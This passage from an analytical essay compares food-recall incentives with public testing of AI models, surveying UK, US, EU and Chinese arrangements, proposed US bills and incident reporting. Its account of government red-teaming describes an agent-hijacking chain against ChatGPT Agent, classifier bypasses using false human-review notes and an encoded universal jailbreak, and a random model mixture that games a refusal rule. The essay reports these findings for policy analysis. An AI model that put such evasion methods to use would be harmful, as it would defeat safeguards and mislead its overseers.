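The leading cause of recalls also depends on what people count. In PIRG's figures for 2025, undeclared allergens caused 39% of announcements and microbes caused 34%. By Sedgwick's count of recalled units, such as packets or jars, bacteria accounted for about 70% and allergens for about 12%. Zhang, Wong and Schaneberg (*Microbiological Hazards, Not Undeclared Allergens, Dominate United States Food Recalls*, 2026) examined 24,761 FDA records from 2013 to 2025, with a separate record for each product, and also found that microbes were the leading cause. A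 contaminated ingredient can affect dozens of products at once, whereas a labelling mistake often affects only one.

A fall in recalls is just as ambiguous. Meat and poultry producers issued only five recalls for bacteria in 2025, the fewest in two decades apart from 2020, according to the law firm Pritzker Hageman's *2025 meat and poultry recalls for bacteria mark historic low* (2026). The meat may have been cleaner, or companies and inspectors may have looked for bacteria less. Gizmodo's *Food safety complaints for meat, poultry, and eggs spiked 40% in 2025* reports that complaints to the Department of Agriculture rose by 40% in the 2025 fiscal year. That doesn't show which explanation is right, because the most common complaint was about foreign objects, which people can see, unlike bacteria.

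### Who found the problem

A change in companies' own testing should affect recalls that begin with a company's test, but not those that begin with an inspection or an outbreak. None of these counts separates the two kinds. Page lists several ways a problem can be discovered, including company tests, government inspections, customer complaints and illness investigations, but gives no totals. Press releases only sometimes mention the source.

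Calling a recall "voluntary" is weak evidence that the company acted on its own. In 2011 California's health department found too much lead in a sour cherry chew bar, and the company announced a "voluntary" recall. Since that year the FDA has also been able to order a recall if a company refuses. It had done so only twice by March 2018, but companies that recall food voluntarily know that it can force them to.

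Henderson reports that 11 of the 28 outbreak investigations in 2025 led to a recall. Microbes caused about 109 of PIRG's 320 announcements that year. Even if each of the 11 outbreaks led to several announcements, tests by companies, their customers or the government probably prompted many of the rest of the 109. The figures don't show how many of those tests the companies ran themselves.

A company still seems to have a considerable chance of escaping blame. Investigators failed to identify a food in 41% of the outbreak investigations they completed in 2025, up from 21% in 2024. With so few outbreaks a year, the increase could be partly chance, but a company deciding whether to test can't assume that officials will trace every outbreak.

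American car recall records are more useful because they show whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car safety regulator, influenced a recall or the manufacturer acted without its influence. Similar records for food would show whether companies were finding a larger share of the problems themselves. The classification is still imperfect, because a carmaker that expects an investigation may announce a recall early.

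Food agencies would also need to know how many tests companies run. If companies reported fewer cases of *Listeria*, their factories might be cleaner or their staff might be taking fewer swabs, and agencies couldn't tell which from the number of recalls.

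## Who tests AI models from outside today, and what have they found?

An American food inspector can walk into a factory and swab the drains, which is how officials linked nSpired to its sick customers. Few public testers of AI models have comparable power. In Britain and the United States, the developer decides whether officials get access to an unreleased model. The European Union gained the power to demand access only in August 2026. China makes companies pass a test before launch, but the test mostly covers what a chatbot may say.

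The table compares the main arrangements as of December 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models.

| | Legal basis | Can the developer refuse? | Access | After a bad result | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None of its own | Yes | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer decides what to do | Selected results |
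| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Yes, unless the model is open-weight | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer decides what to do | Mostly reports on Chinese models |
| NSA test | Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Up to 30 days before other partners get the model | No stated penalty | None, as the test is classified |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | No | On demand, with no fixed period | The Commission can restrict or recall the model | No duty to publish evaluations |
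| Chinese regulators | Rules on generative AI services | Not if it wants to serve the Chinese public | The service, before launch | No launch | A list of services that passed |
| California and New York | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | There is no official test to refuse | None | The developer must follow its own safety policy | The developer's summary of its own tests |

### Testing by agreement

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law gives it power over developers, so it cannot demand an unreleased model or delay a launch. It reports its findings to the developer and publishes some results, usually without details that would help an attacker.

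In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners abroad. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies." Britain had no legal means to object. If an American review takes up the weeks before a launch, UK AISI may not get the model until its public release.

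CAISI also works by agreement with developers. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists nearly the same tasks for the centre as NIST does today. The centre runs unclassified tests for dangers, assesses foreign models, and must protect American technology from burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

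A bad result from CAISSI has no automatic consequence, but it could cost a developer some sales. The centre, then called CAISI, agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, evaluate models before purchase. CAISSI also influences how others test. NIST says the centre is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do.

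### The NSA's test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs the NSA's director to use a classified set of tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model it is developing crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. The developer and officials then choose together which partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public release may be much later.

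Each of these steps depends on the developer. A developer can avoid being told that its model is covered by not asking for a ruling. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or prior approval, and it sets no penalty for a developer whose model proves alarmingly good at hacking. It also concerns only hacking, so a model could go through the whole process without anyone checking whether it can help with a biological weapon.

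Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework by the order's deadline. But the White House still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order doesn't publicly define a covered model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors.

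It is less clear how voluntary this is in practice. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed that among the open questions in July. The same month, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models. CNBC's article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

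A company that sells to the government or fears regulation may find such requests hard to refuse. But an informal request is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because officials can drop it at any time and nobody outside has a right to know what they asked for or found.

The White House has also encouraged companies to hire their own testers. In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits of the companies' internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*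 (2026), so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

### What the law requires

Of the arrangements in the table, only the EU's AI Act lets officials demand to test a model for catastrophic dangers and punish a refusal. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers to evaluate these models and reduce the risks they find.

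The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's normal interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

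The AI Office can use these powers when a developer's documents leave it unsure whether the developer has complied, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The powers don't provide for a routine test before every launch, so the office might not test for a danger that nobody has noticed.

Routine outside testing comes instead from the code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days.

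Both exceptions are reasonable, since there are few good evaluators and many new models are small updates. But a developer that would rather not know what testing would find has a reason to decide that its new model is similar to the last, or to advertise for evaluators on terms that few would accept. It can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance some other way.

China's rules are compulsory but mostly cover other dangers. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable.

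A company can't launch in China without this assessment, but a model that is excellent at hacking could still pass. The rules also govern services for people in China, not files that a company puts online for the rest of the world. So Z.ai or DeepSeek can satisfy the rules without running the weapons and hacking tests that the Future of Life Institute looked for and couldn't find.

American states have chosen to require reports from developers instead of testing models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed it for catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using models inside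 the company. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Under both laws, developers write the policies they must follow. This comes close to the arrangement Polinsky and Shavell warned about, in which a company must disclose what it finds but has only a weak duty to look.

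### Faults that British and American testers found

The most detailed accounts of what public testers have found in American models come from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access to learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released product. They found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

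The combined attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but customers had already been using the product.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company launched ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without the usual refusals and let them read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its monitoring system or changing how it enforced its rules.

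Anthropic gave both bodies several versions of its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, before putting them into use. The testers got past early versions by adding notes that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting answers to many forbidden questions. It encoded harmful exchanges so the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic patched the first weakness and redesigned its safeguards to deal with the second.

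These cases show that government testers can find serious faults that a well-funded developer has missed. They are weaker evidence about dangers a developer would prefer not to discover, because they all involve security holes or weak safeguards, which a developer usually wants to fix. Neither company describes postponing a launch because of the findings, and the companies chose which cases to describe.

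UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But finding them was getting harder. The testers needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

Public testers can also compare rival developers' models on the same tasks. In 2026 UK AISI tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could hack. On AISI's hardest set of separate tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Digital Today. The scores were close, even though Anthropic had at first given Mythos to only a handful of partners, while GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's main model. A customer or regulator who judged the models by how each company restricted access might have thought Mythos was much better at hacking.

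UK AISI also tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it without help in two of ten attempts. No model had completed a second simulated attack, on industrial control systems.

### Chinese models that nobody had to ask to test

The developer's consent matters much less for open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment a month later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff downloaded the model's files and ran them on CAISI's own servers. Z.ai therefore had no way to limit or watch the tests. To check that they had set the model up correctly, the staff reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

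CAISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, none of which Z.ai had reported results for. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than American models did.

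CAISI could also check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. A private test is fairer because a developer can't have trained its model on the questions.

But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals in place, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them. This probably made little difference to the exploit tasks, because the model never refused them. It matters more for biology, where CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Its assessment therefore can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a biological weapon.

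UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found that its hacking ability was four to seven months behind that of the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

In July the two bodies jointly examined Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its files by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, this quick assessment used only a selection of the testers' hacking tests and based its overall score on a single benchmark.

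That benchmark was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It scores the model on how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Tester | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 |
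|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Z.ai | 54.4% | Not reported |

CAISI alone had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% earlier in July, so small differences between such figures mean little.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation is also easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network. Still, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to attack, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

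Neither government could prevent Moonshot from publishing the files. They could only warn people who might have to defend against the model.

Z.ai itself gave the warning about its next model. On 14 August, it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the files for two weeks of testing and safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its description of *GLM-5.3*, the company says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. The announcement was also good advertising, but it was a striking change for a developer that had published no tests for hacking when the Future of Life Institute compared companies in June.

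KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that, by Z.ai's scores, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. But on the same benchmark, CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic shared with only a few partners in April. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently, so the comparison is rough. If it is close to right, a model that people could download in late August almost matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

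According to NIST, CAISI also published findings on GLM-5.3, but only after the model's files were public. By then nobody could withdraw them, though officials could still help defenders prepare.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the US Senate for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". Congress had been considering a milder draft, the Great American AI Act, which would make federal testing voluntary. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would write CAISI into law, which would make the centre harder for a future administration to abolish. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

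By early December Congress had three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in who would do the testing and what developers could still avoid.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have required large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The new version relies on independent verification organisations. A large developer probably couldn't decline an evaluation, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards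 that its model would have to meet.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing here too, and a developer could decline it only by not releasing the model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, it would mainly replace private requests with a duty that courts could enforce and Congress could examine.

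The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies' own staff could use them and before release. This would leave developers the least room to decline, since they could no longer avoid the tests by keeping a model in-house. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and CAISI could limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities.

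In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar plan, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. Leading developers couldn't decline under this plan either, and they would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is tougher than a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers the month before. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases harder to stop.

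None of these proposals is law. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, developers could still decline most tests until September 2028.

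## Does a public tester remove the incentive not to know?

A public tester removes a developer's choice about whether to test its model only if the developer can't withhold the model. Developers of open-weight models can't withhold them, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to the most capable closed models. In Britain and the United States, developers of closed models can still refuse access. A developer that would rather not know what its model can do has the same reason to refuse an official test as to skip its own.

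If a developer refuses to let officials test a model, the officials' chance of finding a dangerous fault, *d*, is zero. Refusing outright looks bad, so the developer may prefer to hand over the model a few days before launch, or to let officials try only the finished product with its safeguards on, which still keeps *d* low.

### What compulsory access leaves open

A legal right to test is of little use to officials who don't know a model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without mandatory reporting, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone in government had heard of it. It recommends that governments make developers report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware. Hardware is the hardest of these for a developer to stay ignorant of, since a company that never tests its model's hacking ability still knows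 how many chips it has bought.

Officials who do get access may see only the model's answers to their questions. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what a regulator can enforce from answers alone. Suppose a rule requires a chatbot to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests in each of two areas, hacking and biology. One model refuses all the hacking requests but only 65% of the biology ones, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, its service refuses 82.5% of each kind on average and passes.

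Singh and colleagues show, roughly, that a regulator can exclude every developer that breaks a rule and none that obey it only if no mixture of failing models can pass. Rules with several separate requirements usually don't meet this condition. The developer in the example gives its customers the same mixture that officials tested, so it hasn't cheated in the ordinary sense. But an attacker can repeat a refused request until it reaches the weaker model. Officials who could test each model separately would notice the weakness.

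### Leaving the work to the state

A public tester may also give a developer a reason to test less itself. In the earlier example, where a model has a 20% chance of having a fault, testing costs the developer an average of $8 million, while not testing costs it an average of $4 million if there is a 5% chance that someone traces the harm.

Now suppose that a public tester examines every model before release, finds the fault with chance *d* and makes the company fix it. A company that hasn't tested its faulty model pays 30 for the fix if the tester finds the fault. If the tester misses it, the company faces an expected payment of 5% of the 400 in harm, which is 20. Not testing therefore costs

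0.2 × (30*d* + 20(1 − *d*)) = 4 + 2*d*.

Even if the tester never misses, this is 6, which is less than 8, so the company leaves testing to the state. The public is still better off, because expected harm falls from 80 to 80(1 − *d*).

The company would test for itself if it had to pay an extra amount *P* whenever the public tester found a fault in its model. Not testing would then cost 4 + 2*d* + 0.2*dP*, which is more than 8 when

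*P* > 20/*d* − 10.

| Tester's chance of finding the fault | Cost of not testing, without *P* | Expected harm if the company does not test | *P* needed to make the company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80 | None is enough |
| 50% | 5 | 40 | More than 30 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 16 | More than 15 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 | More than 10 |

A public tester can make things worse if the company was already testing. Suppose the chance of tracing a harm is 15% instead of 5%. Without a public tester, not testing costs 12, so the company tests and fixes every fault it finds. With a public tester, not testing costs 12 − 6*d*, which is below 8 once *d* is more than two-thirds. If the public tester finds four out of five faults, the company stops testing and expected harm rises from 0 to 16. An extra charge of just over 5 would prevent this.

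*P* can be the cost of a delayed launch rather than a fine. If officials have some way to hold up a launch and find a serious fault a week before the advertised date, the delay could easily cost a large developer more than $30 million. That gives the developer a good commercial reason to look for faults first.

### Evidence from banks and factories

Small American banks give the clearest evidence that public checks can displace private ones. In March 2006 the Federal Reserve, which supervises companies that own banks, stopped requiring detailed quarterly accounts from those with assets between $150 million and $500 million. Its staff had used the accounts to look for early signs of trouble. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* compares listed companies that gained this exemption with larger ones that didn't. The exempt companies' spending on internal controls rose by 25%, which suggests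 they had been relying on the Federal Reserve for some of their checking.

The private checks didn't fully replace the official ones. Managers at the exempt companies disguised their results more, and the companies' market value fell by 7% relative to the value in their accounts. The shareholders had a strong reason to want better checks, because they would bear any hidden losses. A developer's shareholders have less to gain from learning that its model can help with a weapon, so the developer might not do more of its own testing if a public tester withdrew.

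*Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?* (2017) finds that outside auditors charge banks less than they charge similar firms and finish their reports sooner, especially where supervision is more intense. Banks also disclosed fewer accounting problems. Supervision may have left fewer problems to find, or the auditors may not have looked as hard.

Inspections, by contrast, seem to have encouraged polluters to report their own breaches. *Turning Themselves In* found that facilities were more likely to disclose breaches of environmental law under an American self-reporting programme if officials had recently inspected them or taken action against them. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that Michigan factories under stricter rules were more likely to check their own compliance. Factories with poor records were less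 likely to check, although they probably had the most to find. The checks had no significant long-run effect on compliance, so more private testing doesn't always achieve much.

One likely reason for the difference is that a polluter can expect a fine if inspectors find a breach first. Bad publicity may have the same effect. *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* examines government *Salmonella* tests at American chicken slaughterhouses. In 2006 officials introduced a simple performance measure and threatened to name the worst plants, and results improved at all kinds of plant. After the naming began in 2008, results improved again among the better plants. These are comparisons over time, so something else may have contributed to the improvements, but they fit the idea that companies respond more to a public test when a bad result harms them.

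Public testing may only temporarily lead developers to test more. Large accounting firms inspect some of their own staff's audits, and which ones they inspect is often predictable. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that staff work harder on the audits their firm ends up inspecting and put in less effort after a good rating. A developer might likewise test one model thoroughly because officials will examine it, then test the next version much less.

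A cooperative relationship with regulators can also encourage companies to check for problems. *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) found that chemical plants generally tested their own wastewater more often when they had such a relationship. This held only where monitoring and enforcement were fairly light, and seemed to reverse where they were strong. UK AISI and CAISI both work cooperatively and cannot punish developers, so their present approach may encourage developers to test. It could work less well if testing became compulsory.

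### Being told the result

UK AISI and CAISI tell developers what they find. In the worked example, telling the developer about a fault is enough to get it fixed, because a company that knowingly releases a faulty model has to pay in full for the harm the fault causes.

For the same reason, the company would rather not let the tester in. Refusing costs it 4 on average, and agreeing costs 4 + 2*d*. The difference is at most 2, so free expert advice or the government's goodwill could easily make up for it. But the difference grows if fixes are unreliable. Suppose one in ten fixes fails, and the tester's report then makes the company certain to pay in full. A fault that officials find now costs 30 + 0.1 × 400, or 70, and agreeing to the test costs 4 + 10*d*.

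In a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the emissions, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) note in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that officials would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't looked.

A developer may find a government tester's report even more awkward than its own records, because it can't deny receiving the report and doesn't control the government's copy. It could therefore ask officials to describe problems only in conversation, or invite them to test only its safeguards, where it wants help anyway. Most of the faults that OpenAI and Anthropic have said officials found were in their safeguards.

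### How PulseNet differs from testing AI models

Food companies had no such invitation to refuse. PulseNet starts with evidence that the company never held.

| | PulseNet | Testing an AI model before release |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the search | Someone falls ill | An agreement or a legal demand |
| Who holds the evidence | Patients, doctors and public laboratories | The developer, unless the model is open-weight |
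| Effect on the chance of tracing a harm | Raises it | Little or none |
| Does someone have to be hurt first? | Yes | No |

In the worked example, better tracing reduces expected harm more than a good public tester does. If the chance that someone traces the harm rises from 5% to just over 10%, the company tests for itself and fixes the fault, so expected harm falls to zero. A public tester would have to catch every fault to achieve the same result.

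This depends on the company being able to pay, so better tracing is a more promising remedy for fraud or small break-ins than for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. For a disaster, officials need to find the fault before release.

AI harms are also harder to trace. Investigators can match bacterial DNA years later, but a fraudulent email seldom shows which model wrote it. Several models could have written much the same text, and the fraudster may have edited it. Even after a break-in, the victim's records may not be enough to identify the model, as Hugging Face found before OpenAI came forward.

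A developer's log of what users asked and what its model answered is the closest equivalent to an isolate. But as Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out, private companies hold most of the information about how models perform after release. Investigators may have to ask the company they suspect for the evidence, and if the model is open-weight, the company may not have a log.

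### Reporting AI incidents

Incident reporting, in which developers, users or victims tell an official body or a public database that something has gone wrong, is the closest thing AI has to disease surveillance. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm and near misses as incidents. They found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI.

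Requiring developers to report incidents does less than PulseNet to remove the benefit of ignorance, because a developer can report only what it knows. A developer that doesn't look into complaints or search its logs will have fewer incidents to report. California's law also sets up a hotline for the public, which is closer to a doctor sending in a stool sample, but many complaints would still go to the developer. Wei and Heim note that some developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what happened.

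Volunteers run several public databases of AI incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports. It covered tangible harm from released systems but not near misses or newly discovered weaknesses. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, partly because industry and government contribute little.

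Pesticide reporting may be a better precedent, because pesticides, like AI models, can hurt people far from the buyer. In the United States, information about pesticide injuries comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, and goes to several state and federal agencies. No manufacturer can cut off all of these sources by declining to investigate. A similar system for AI might collect reports from banks, hospitals and computer security firms as well as from developers. Someone would still have to identify the model involved, and a bank that notices more convincing fraud may not know which one was used.

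Officials want companies to report mistakes so that others can learn from them, but they also want a reporting system to hold companies responsible for harm. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare, because people don't volunteer reports to a body that may fine them. They suggest separate systems, and cite NASA's collection of aviation reports as a model because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. They also mention that a regulator may avoid asking for reports if it thinks they will make it look bad, so officials can be strategically ignorant too.

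Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reports of risks and incidents only with developers that submit their own. This would make knowing about risks more useful to a developer but would not reduce the legal risk of knowing, so it would probably encourage developers to report shared technical problems more than embarrassing ones.

Reports must also have consequences to change what companies do. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that California penalises developers for failing to report serious incidents but creates no new liability for the harm itself. A report could still help a victim sue under existing law if the victim learned of it.

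### Requiring companies to test

Requiring developers to test as well is the most direct way to complete the remedy. In the worked example, when the chance of tracing a harm is 5%, testing costs the company 4 more than not testing, so an expected penalty of just over 4 for skipping the test would make testing the cheaper choice. It is much easier for officials to establish whether a test took place than whether a model caused a harm.

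But the company would then look for the cheapest test that satisfied the law. Suppose a token test costs 0.1 and finds the fault one time in ten. The company's total cost would be 4.3, hardly more than if it didn't test. The law therefore has to set a minimum standard for the test. One possible model is Britain's financial regulator, which Guerreiro and colleagues note has let firms try new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, an approach more than 50 other regulators have copied. Such trials are better at finding common side effects than rare misuse. A trial with a few thousand ordinary customers might show that a chatbot gives bad financial advice, but any of them would be unlikely to try to make a weapon.

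### Making ignorance more expensive

Another approach is to let companies choose not to test but make that choice more expensive. Pfaff and Sanchirico observe that testing makes a company easier to catch, since it produces documents and alerts employees to the problem. A fine that is right for a company that has tested is therefore too low for one that hasn't, which is less likely to be caught. Ideally, officials would impose larger fines on companies that haven't tested, so that both kinds of company can expect to pay for the harm they cause.

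Officials usually can't tell whether a company has tested for a harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging this by how officials found the harm. In their example, officials discover a harm 30% of the time if the company has tested and 15% of the time if it hasn't. Documents revealing the harm contribute to 70% of these discoveries at companies that tested and 20% at companies that didn't.

| | Company tested | Company did not test |
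|---|---|---|
| Officials find the harm with the help of documents | 21% | 3% |
| Officials find the harm without documents | 9% | 12% |
| Expected fine, as a share of the harm | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes a fine of one and a third times the harm if documents helped, and eight times the harm if they didn't. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the totals are correct only with one and a third.) Under these fines, the company loses nothing by testing and still has to pay for problems it leaves unfixed.

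This scheme would be hard to apply to AI. Officials would need to know the percentages, and there have been few cases to learn them from. Pfaff and Sanchirico also assume that a company can pay any fine, but a developer that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe couldn't pay a fine of eight times that amount.

The "inverse negligence" proposal needs less information about how officials found the problem. A company pays extra for harm caused by a fault that it would have fixed if it had known about it. This nearly reverses the American law of punitive damages, which punishes a company for what it knew. In the worked example, the company would have fixed the fault for 30, so it would owe the extra fine. But if officials could impose that fine only after someone traced a harm, which happens 5% of the time, the extra fine would have to exceed $400 million, on top of the ordinary $400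 million.

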